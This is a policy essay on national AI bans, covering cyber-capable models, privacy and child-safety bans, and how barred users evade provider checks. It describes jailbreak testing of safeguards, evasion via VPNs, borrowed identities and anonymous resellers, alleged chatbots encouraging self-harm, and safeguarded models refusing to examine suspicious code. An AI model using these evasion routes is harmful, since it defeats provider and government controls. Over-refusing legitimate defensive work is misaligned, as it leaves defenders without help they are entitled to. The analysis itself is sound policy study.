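Foreign defenders have had limited access. The British government had enough access to test Mythos Preview, and AISI and CAISI worked together in July to compare the strongest American models with Kimi K3. Through testing, a government can learn how urgently its hospitals and power grids need repairs, but it needs to use the model in other ways to make them. The clearance of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, so foreign banks still could not use it.

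UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of what a foreign security team would have had to work with. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between step 28 and step 29. In another test, the strongest models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

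These tests measure the ability to attack, so they may exaggerate what a defender loses. A defender who has found a flaw can usually fix it without building a working exploit, and several weaker models also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. AISI and CAISI had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards. A customer abroad would get the version with safeguards, which may refuse to examine suspicious code at all. In that case, a weaker model that answers can be more useful.

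Some defenders already use open-weight models. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The American network company Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for vulnerabilities in code. A bank in São Paulo can run either on its own machines without the US government's permission. But attackers can download the same models, so the bank gets no head start and has to find flaws in its systems at least as quickly as they do.

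## What can a ban protect people from?

A ban can protect people from harm from their own use of a model, such as when a company abroad stores their private documents or a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions. It protects them much less from people in other countries who use the model against them. A bank in São Paulo is no safer from foreign hackers if Brazil bars Brazilians from the model the hackers use. Privacy and child safety are therefore better reasons for an inbound ban than hacking or catastrophe, which call for controls where companies build and host the models.

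### Data and surveillance

Italy's regulator had several grounds for its 2023 order besides the leak of payment details. *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the regulator saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model, and that OpenAI did not tell people about it. In its final decision, the regulator added that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024).

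Italy's block on ChatGPT could not undo OpenAI's data collection, because the company had already trained on the data, including data about Italians who had never used ChatGPT. But the block helped the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, press OpenAI for changes. Its conditions for lifting the block included a tool that let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. Italians kept such rights after the four-week block ended. A fine might have achieved the same result more slowly, though a court annulled the one that the Garante later imposed.

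DeepSeek also raises the worry that a foreign state might read users' data. Under its privacy policy, the company stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China (Insurance Journal, *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*, 2026). Italy acted first, asking the company in January 2025 what data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China (Tech.co, *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?*). Australia cited national security, and South Korean officials cited the way DeepSeek collected data (Fortune, 2025). Other governments followed (Claims Journal, *Government Regulators Increase Scrutiny of DeepSeek for Security and Privacy*, 2025; OECD, *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns*, 2025; GZERO Media), but few restricted use by anyone other than their own staff.

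| Place | Who is affected | Measure in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Everyone | Nationwide ban on privacy grounds | GZERO Media |
| Germany | Everyone | Regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Claims Journal |
| South Korea | Government staff, then everyone | Block on government devices, then a halt to downloads | Fortune, GZERO Media |
| Australia | Government staff | Ban on government devices | Insurance Journal |
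| Taiwan | Public agencies | Ban on use | OECD |
| Czech Republic | Public administration | Ban on all DeepSeek services | Insurance Journal |
| India | Finance ministry staff | Request to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT for official work | Claims Journal |
| United States | Staff of several states | Bans on state-owned devices | GZERO Media |

Parts of the US federal government also imposed their own DeepSeek bans well before the 2026 order to civilian agencies. The Navy barred its members from using DeepSeek "in any capacity", according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* reported that Commerce Department bureaus told staff not to open a DeepSeek website on a work device.

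The case for extending such a ban to everyone is that ordinary people cannot judge what a foreign intelligence service might do with their questions, and that they lose little because other chatbots are about as good. This argument applies only to the hosted service. A student asking for algebra help also reveals much less than an official drafting a trade proposal, so a device ban covers many of the most sensitive uses while taking far less away from people. India's request covered ChatGPT too, because confidential documents are at risk on any outside company's servers.

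### A head start for defenders

Delaying the release of a strong hacking model gives defenders time to fix software before attackers can use the model to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

Project Glasswing is the best test of this idea so far. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to release the model publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers.

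There was good reason to worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found Mythos Preview significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that its skill at building exploits was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk.

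A flaw remains dangerous until someone has checked, reported and fixed it, and users have installed the fix. Glasswing sped up the search. Anthropic reported in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By July the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure came from Anthropic's survey of some of the partners and did not include a count of fixes.

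Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
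| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. A fixed flaw may still be open on the computers of people who have not updated their software.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is too harsh in describing 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, under 1%, as "a staggering failure". The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which is incomplete. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. The figures also leave out flaws that companies like Mozilla fixed in their own products. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no outside reviewer has checked, so nobody knows how many need fixing.

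Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate in its ledger as a bug that matches another of its own findings. The rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in two months therefore mainly means that Claude found the same bugs more than once. VulnCheck also cites the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but it is weak evidence for that. Because Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, its claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real overstates how many separate flaws it found.

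The evidence that the project burdened maintainers is stronger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and another six described real but minor flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

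It is harder to tell whether keeping the model from the public helped. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI notes that spending on the search for flaws had also surged, and that older models might have found many of the same ones. Security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Companies using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, which is quicker than waiting for volunteers, but the figure still suggests that wide access to a good model can help defenders a lot.

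The best argument for the pause is that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits. Defenders need exploits less than attackers do, so withholding the model probably hindered attackers more. Only two of the 442 catalogued flaws are known to have led to real attacks. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the low number could equally mean that the fixes came in time. The head start probably made large companies' software safer but did less for open-source projects, where the main obstacle was a shortage of people to check and fix flaws.

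Even if Glasswing were a complete success, it would not justify a ban by nationality. Anthropic chose partners based on the software they maintain and withheld Mythos Preview from almost everyone else, including Americans. People abroad still benefited, because a Firefox user in Nairobi gets the same update as one in Boston. But they would not get fixes for software that only their own hospital or tax office uses, and an outbound ban would stop local programmers from using the best model to look for flaws in it.

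Vetting individual organisations is one alternative. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with fewer restrictions for security professionals. The Hacker News reported that, in a test of 50 hacking tasks on Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the lowest level of vetted access and none at the next. The lowest level may therefore be too strict for some defenders, but a hospital in Canada could at least apply for a higher one.

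### Harm to users

The case for protecting people from their own use of AI is strongest for children, since few people think a 12-year-old should have to judge the risks alone. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It responds that its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

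The lawsuits contain unproven allegations, and we can't estimate from a collection of terrible cases how often ChatGPT harms people or how often it helps someone in distress. But even if every allegation is true, a ban on the newest model would be a poor remedy, because a lonely teenager can have a dangerous conversation with a much older model. To prevent such conversations, a government would have to restrict all chatbots, at least for children.

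In 2023, Italy tried to restrict children's access to ChatGPT. Children could lie about their age at login, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also demanded a plan to start real age checks by the end of September. The checks would exclude children under 13, and older children without a parent's consent. Such a rule leaves adults with the full model, though they may have to prove their age.

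A narrower ban can forbid one use of AI. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A designer who uses an image model for posters loses nothing. In the formula for the loss from a ban, the gap in value for legitimate users is close to zero, and the harm avoided could be large. Some people will still make such pictures with open-weight image models on their own computers, but a ban that stops only the apps that are easiest to use may still protect many victims.

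This approach works when lawmakers can separate the harmful use from the others. They can do this with nudification apps, which nobody needs for their job. The conversations in the OpenAI lawsuits are harder to ban separately, because the same ability to talk about feelings may comfort one user and worsen another's delusions. Age limits and stronger safeguards suit that problem better than a list of banned products.

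### Catastrophic risk

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

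Supporters of such a bill can argue that some disasters would be irreversible, so governments should act before there is proof. Even a small chance of a very large disaster is worth a lot to avoid. To use invented numbers, removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be worth $10 billion. But if laboratories elsewhere carried on and the ban lowered the risk by only a tenth, the ban would be worth $1 billion. The case for a national ban therefore depends as much on how far it lowers the risk as on how large the risk is.

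Developers admit that their safeguards have limits. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with new safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. This supports caution about releasing models that are good at hacking, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might be dangerous even if nobody misused it.

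A ban on use would do little against that second danger, because a laboratory could still train the system and run it internally. The Sanders–Casar bill covers development for this reason. It would bind the American laboratories, which have usually been the first to reach new abilities, so it could delay a disaster for people everywhere. The likely objection is that Chinese laboratories are only months behind. The bill alone would not stop them, though they might catch up more slowly without new American models to learn from.

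Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something more limited in an essay shortly before the June order. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors find that it poses unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated the idea on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, asking for a process in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

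Such a process would have forced the government to state its evidence before withdrawing Fable 5, and assessors could have tested whether the disputed bypass was dangerous. It would also have treated users more consistently, since a model too dangerous for users in Toronto is presumably too dangerous for users in Ohio. The main drawbacks are that an assessment delays everyone's access even when the model is safe, and that Anthropic can afford assessors more easily than a start-up can. A rule about release also leaves the model available inside the company, so it does not address the danger that worries Sanders and Casar most.

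### When the danger comes from abroad

The most common reply to all these arguments is that one country gains little from a ban if people elsewhere keep using the model. Whether this is right depends on whose use causes the harm.

| Harm | Whose use causes it | Effect of an inbound ban |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company gets private data | The victim's own | Stops most new data from going there |
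| A chatbot encourages self-harm | The victim's own | Helps only if it covers similar chatbots |
| Fake nude pictures | Often someone the victim knows | Helps if both live in the country |
| Hacking | Anyone with an internet connection | Stops only attackers at home |
| Catastrophe | A developer or user anywhere | Very little |

For hacking, the reply is mostly right. Suppose 2% of the attacks on a country's companies come from inside the country. An inbound ban that every local attacker obeyed would prevent at most 2% of the attacks, and criminals are unlikely to obey it. The companies' security teams would also lose the model, so the ban could easily leave the country less safe.

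A national ban can mostly work without other countries joining it when the aim is to protect users' data or protect users from harm. While Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italians who obeyed the block sent OpenAI no new questions, even though the French kept using it. A ban can also help people abroad, as when OpenAI made some of the information Italy had demanded available outside Europe. OpenAI did this because it wanted its Italian customers back, a reason to negotiate that a hacking group doesn't have.

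The country that hosts a model has more power over foreign misuse, because it can order the provider to cut off users abroad. Such an outbound ban can delay attackers until they find a way around it or a similar open-weight model appears. It also cuts off every honest user abroad, unless the provider can tell them apart from attackers.

### What the public wants

Americans are worried about AI, but the main polls do not show how much access they would give up for safety. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from a month earlier, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human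 survival. People who want companies to slow down could still be very angry about losing access to a chatbot in the middle of a job.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A ban might therefore be more popular in Germany than in Indonesia, even if both countries faced the same danger.

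The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues comes closer to measuring the trade-off, because it estimated how much users value access in dollars. The typical American user placed a low value on it, so many might accept a ban for a fairly modest gain in safety. A government that also wanted the support of the minority who value AI most would have to show them a much larger danger.

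## Can companies keep barred users out of models they host?

Companies can probably shut out most casual users in barred countries and most businesses whose owners are publicly known, but only from models the companies host. A reseller or laboratory with a budget can often get back in, though the price depends on how closely the provider checks. Screening also affects people the ban does not cover, because a provider that cannot tell which users are barred must either let barred people in or turn permitted people away.

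### What a provider can see

A provider has to guess who its users are from a handful of signals, each of which fails in its own way.

| Signal | What it indicates | Barred users it can miss | Permitted users it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection comes from | People with a VPN | Travellers, staff on an employer's VPN |
| Phone number | The country that issued it | People with a foreign number | Migrants who kept their old number |
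| Payment card | The bank's country | People with a bank account abroad, anyone on a free plan | Migrants who kept their old bank |
| Identity document | Name and nationality | People who use someone else's document | Citizens of a barred country who live elsewhere |
| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Firms with hidden owners | Firms with complicated but permitted owners |
| Pattern of use | Language, working hours, links between accounts | People who behave like everyone else | Emigrants, night-shift workers |

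No provider appears to have published error rates for these checks, so we know what kinds of mistakes they make but not how often.

The evidence a company should check depends on what the rule forbids. A network address helps enforce a rule about location, but it doesn't show nationality. A passport does, but a Russian passport holder may live in Auckland. Anthropic's rules depend on location and ownership. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), they exclude people physically in an unsupported region such as Russia or China, companies registered there, and those companies' employees anywhere in the world. They also exclude companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

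Providers tend to rely on signals that are easy to check and ask for more evidence when something looks wrong. Early versions of ChatGPT required only a network address and a phone number from a permitted country. Anthropic may now ask for an identity check when someone connects from an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

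### What small error rates do to 200 million users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 200 million users and 1% of them are barred. Its check catches 95% of the barred users and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Barred users | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2 million | 198 million |
| Blocked | 1.9 million | 3.96 million |
| Let through | 100,000 | 194.04 million |

The check stops 1.9 million barred users and misses 100,000, but it also blocks 3.96 million legitimate ones, who make up about two in three of the people it turns away. Legitimate users outnumber barred ones 99 to 1, so wrongly blocking even 2% of them affects more people than the check correctly blocks. The company would have to cut that rate to just under 1% to block as many barred users as legitimate ones.

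The company could instead ask the flagged users for identification. If this second check clears 95% of the legitimate users and correctly identifies 90% of the barred ones, wrongful blocks fall to 198,000, but the number of barred users who get through rises to 290,000. The check also requires 3.96 million legitimate users to submit documents. If a tenth of them refuse, about 574,000 legitimate users lose access.

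An outbound ban on all foreigners would have the opposite problem. If 70% of the 200 million users were foreign, the original check would let 7 million foreigners through and wrongly block 1.2 million citizens.

How strictly a provider checks its users depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A company that geoblocks a country by choice loses a customer whenever it wrongly blocks someone, so it has a reason to check loosely, while one that faces criminal penalties has a reason to block anyone whose eligibility is in doubt. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality. This blocked every barred user, but also everyone who was allowed access.

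The example also treats the 95% as fixed, although people respond to being blocked. If a third of the 1.9 million blocked users returned without the check detecting them, the number of barred users on the service would rise from 100,000 to over 730,000. Those who returned would be the people who wanted the model most, whether their reasons were good or bad.

### Evasion in 2023

OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023 based on their network addresses, which a VPN can disguise. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared daily Google searches about VPNs and the daily number of Tor users in Italy with those in a weighted mix of other EU countries, chosen to resemble Italy before the block. Both searches and Tor use rose significantly within the first week.

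This is good evidence that some Italians started looking for a way around the block almost immediately, but a poor guide to how many succeeded. People may search for "VPN" only because they are curious about the news, and those who already have one don't need to search. The Tor figures cover all activity on that network, not just visits to ChatGPT.

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), the best-known study of a lasting block, estimated how often scientists used ChatGPT in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish abstracts written before ChatGPT existed from the same abstracts after ChatGPT had polished them. They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023. The figure was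 22.29% for preprints from China, where both OpenAI and the Chinese government had blocked ChatGPT, and 11.07% for those from countries with legal access.

The abstract says use is "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which almost certainly means 7.7 percentage points. If it meant 7.7% more than 11.07%, the figure for restricted countries would be about 11.9%, which is hard to reconcile with 22.29% for China, the source of over 80% of their preprints. In the regressions for biology and medicine, the gap is 7.9 points when every author works in a restricted country, and exactly 7.7 points when only the last author's location counts. The 7.7 figure seems to describe those fields rather than science as a whole, because the gap on arXiv, a server for physics, mathematics and computing papers, is only 2.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the definition.

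In tests, the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of human-written abstracts in biology and medicine and 4% on arXiv. It missed 4% of AI-polished abstracts in biology and medicine and 7% on arXiv. Correcting the 12.6% figure for errors of this size would lower it to about 10% or 11%.

These errors matter more for the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival. On arXiv, estimated use in that period was 2.1 points lower in restricted countries, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was 2.5 or 2.9 points, and statistically significant, when Bao and colleagues assigned preprints to countries by the location of the first or last author alone. Most of the gap is probably an error, because the classifier had already flagged 1.7 points fewer arXiv preprints from restricted countries before ChatGPT existed. It is therefore weak evidence that the block worked at first.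 In biology and medicine there was no gap, and the classifier flagged hardly more preprints than it had before ChatGPT's release. So few scientists anywhere were using ChatGPT to write abstracts that a block could not have made much visible difference.

A more serious problem is that the classifier detects only polished abstracts, not other uses of ChatGPT. A chemist in Shanghai who writes in a second language has more reason to polish an abstract than a chemist in Leeds, who may use ChatGPT every day to write code. The study would count only the chemist in Shanghai. An editor abroad with legal access could also have polished a Chinese abstract, or the researchers could have picked up "delve" from other people's papers. Other chatbots may account for some of the later cases, although Baidu's Ernie did not open to the general public until the end of the period covered by the August estimate.

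Bao and colleagues tried to allow for the greater demand by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries. This makes it less likely that the block kept out many scientists. But China differs from Japan and South Korea in ways other than access to ChatGPT, and use in China might have been even higher without the block. The abstract's conclusion that geographic restriction has "proven ineffective" in science is therefore too strong. The study does show that ChatGPT was not rare among Chinese scientists despite two overlapping blocks.

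Countries that gained access could provide a better test. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Saudi Arabia in August 2023 and to Egypt and Vietnam that November. If use there jumped in the following months, the size of the jump would indicate how many people the block had kept out. But nearly all the preprints from restricted countries came from China, Russia and Iran, so the samples from the other countries would be small.

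Scientists are also unusually comfortable with technology, and Bao and colleagues note that they may be more motivated than other workers to get around a ban. Other people might well have given up. All of this happened when the best-known chatbot was free and asked for little more than a phone number, whereas the leading providers in 2026 check more than that.

### Companies with barred owners

Companies can get around a block based on location because they can register a subsidiary almost anywhere. Anthropic said in September 2025 that companies from restricted regions, including China, were still using its services this way. To stop this, it announced a rule that month barring firms that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. If a Chinese company owned a Dutch holding company that owned 60% of a software firm in Singapore, the Singapore firm would lose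 access.

Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where the companies operate or what their staff would prefer.

In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies even if they worked abroad. Meduza pointed out that the rule dated from 2025 and that the list of supported countries was identical to the one from May. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that, under the policy in force since 12 November, a company is ineligible if it is registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own most of it.

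Ownership rules probably work well against large, established companies. Their owners usually appear in annual reports, their lawyers read the terms of service, and an employee or competitor can report a violation. The rules work less well against a firm set up to hide its owner, since the provider may see only an ordinary business in a permitted country. The rule for employees is even harder to enforce. A programmer in Belgrade who works for a Russian company can open a personal account without revealing the employer.

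The rules also affect people whose own governments have banned nothing. If a Chinese company bought most of a Swedish carmaker, the carmaker's engineers in Gothenburg would lose access to Claude, while engineers at a nearby competitor would keep it. The June outage could not show this loss of competitive position.

### Account closures and identity checks

The newest evidence on individual users comes from complaints about closed accounts. From 1 October 2026, Claude users in Russia reported a wave of closures (The Moscow Times, *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов*, 2026). Anthropic's emails cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. One affected user was head of e-commerce at Yandex, a large Russian technology company, and another had paid $200 a month for over a year. Many users blamed their VPNs, although Anthropic had not announced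 a change of policy (Jin, *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*, 2026).

The user who paid $200 a month had spent over $2,400 on a service that was officially unavailable in Russia. Anthropic's checks had evidently missed at least some people for a long time, including heavy users whose accounts gave it plenty of data to check. The account closures suggest that it can find more of them when it looks harder. But people who still have access have no reason to complain, so these reports can't show what share of barred users Anthropic caught.

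By late October, some users were saying that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes one of them, a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic's rules do not bar anyone for citizenship alone, so this may have been a wrongful block like the one in the invented example. But the subscriber may have worked for a Russian company or used Claude on a visit home.

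Anthropic says it uses verification for security and compliance, but it has not confirmed that it closed any account because of the user's nationality. EconoTimes found that some Chinese passport holders reported closures after verification, while others could still use Claude. This suggests that Anthropic does not apply a simple rule. Its system may weigh several signals, but one that makes many mistakes could produce the same pattern.

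Identity checks have already created a market in other people's identities. In November, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported that sellers in Russia were getting Claude accounts verified with documents belonging to citizens of other former Soviet countries. The report relies on a Telegram channel and does not establish how large the trade is, but it is plausible because Bao and colleagues noted a similar quick trade in approved accounts and foreign phone numbers in 2023. Passports are harder to borrow than phone numbers, so the newer checks should at least raise the price of a verified account.

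A higher price is often enough to keep casual users out. Someone in Novosibirsk who uses Claude for recipes and the occasional letter will probably switch to a permitted chatbot rather than pay a stranger to pass an identity check, but a programmer who earns a living with Claude may pay.

### Resellers

Many people reach a model through another company, such as a model router or AI gateway, which passes its customers' requests on to models from several developers. The developer sees the router's account but may know nothing about the person making the request. A router that allows anonymous use can therefore let barred users get around all the checks a developer makes on its own customers.

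These services can be large. b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, gained over two million users in less than half a year, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Customers could log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. On its busiest day, b.ai handled 18.7 billion tokens.

Some of the two million users are probably not evading access restrictions. Some resellers use pools of cheap accounts to charge only 5% to 30% of the official price, and prices that low would attract customers in Ohio as well as in Shanghai.

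Resellers' customers may also not get the model they pay for. Huxiu cites an audit in which models accessed through resellers scored up to 47% lower than the official versions. About 46% of the tests to identify the model behind a service failed to confirm that it was the advertised one. Some people who use resellers to evade a ban may therefore be getting a weaker model without knowing it. A reseller can also read whatever passes through its servers, which would matter more to a law firm than to a student.

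Since 20 November 2026, services have needed OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models. An app does not need approval merely because it uses a model for its own features, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must maintain safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's and investigate suspected violations. According to Huxiu, they must also refuse any user banned by another approved service. This is hard to do with anonymous accounts, so b.ai would have to change its business or stop offering OpenAI's models.

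Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use Claude through cloud providers, authorised resellers or another company's product. Anthropic monitors use to enforce the policy and can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts.

OpenAI's rule should work against routers that have a brand and a contract to protect. It does less about sellers who pool ordinary accounts, because they don't ask for permission and OpenAI has to find their accounts itself. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who get around its rules may lose access or face other penalties, but losing access is a weak threat to someone who was not supposed to have it. The exception for apps could become another gap, since a chat app with few features of its own is not very different from a router.

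A Huxiu writer suspects that OpenAI could shut down all the resellers but prefers to keep some because they reach customers it cannot easily serve and can report attempts at distillation. This is speculation, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to license some intermediaries instead of closing them all. Approving a router also gives OpenAI some control over how the router treats users OpenAI can't see. A government that wanted OpenAI to exclude a country completely would have to check that approved routers were excluding it too.

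### Laboratories that copy models

Providers have more reason to stop distillation than any other use, since the customer may become a competitor. Distillation was one of Anthropic's reasons for the ownership rule, and according to Huxiu, OpenAI's new rule for routers is also partly a response to it.

Distillation is easier to detect than ordinary use because it requires collecting many answers from the model. A provider may notice that hundreds of accounts are sending similar questions at a steady rate, even if it doesn't know which country they are in. A student in Tehran who asks ten questions a day leaves no such pattern. Monitoring for this pattern also leaves most legitimate users unaffected, though it could flag a university that tests models on a large scale.

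Closing barred users' accounts works mainly by raising their costs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a barred laboratory wants ten million answers and the provider closes each account after 10,000. The laboratory needs 1,000 accounts. If better monitoring lets the provider close each account after 100 answers, the laboratory needs 100,000. At $20 per account, including the cost of passing an identity check, its bill rises from $20,000 to $2 million. That would put off a small start-up or a university group, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could easily pay it. The larger obstacle might be finding 100,000 identities that the provider has not seen before.

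Closing an account also doesn't recover the answers the provider has already delivered. An ordinary user loses access to the model, but a laboratory can keep training its own model on the answers it collected. To prevent distillation, a provider has to catch such accounts before they have collected enough answers to be useful. If it catches them after six months, closing them mostly protects the provider's next model.

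If the provider releases new models every few months, the laboratory has to start collecting again each time. Stricter checks could then put it further behind, even if they never shut it out completely. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much further.

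## Can any rule reach a model whose weights are public?

A rule can reach most people who use the largest open-weight models. These models need so much hardware that few people run their own copies, so most users go through a hosting company, which a government can find and regulate. But governments can't recall the copies people already have, and they can do almost nothing about a small model on a laptop. The developer fully controls access to a model only until it publishes the weights, so a government that wants to keep the model from foreigners has to act before then.

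### From one company to many copies

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. For those 12 days the model was available only as a hosted service. The Chinese government could have kept the weights private with an order to one company, but the US government had no such power over Moonshot.

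Moonshot then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. Because Hugging Face is an American company, the US government could order it to take them down. That would stop new downloads from the main source, but other copies would remain. The model's download page has a button for copying the files to a user's own online storage. A Chinese sharing site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, would not have to obey an American order.

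Other people soon publish altered versions of a popular model. Some compress the weights so they need less memory, and others train the model further for a particular job. The files no longer match the original, so a website that searches for exact copies will miss them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built models on it. A government that banned Chinese models would have to decide whether Rio's model is Chinese. If it is, the ban affects a Brazilian city. If it isn't, anyone can get around the ban by training a Chinese model a little further and renaming it.

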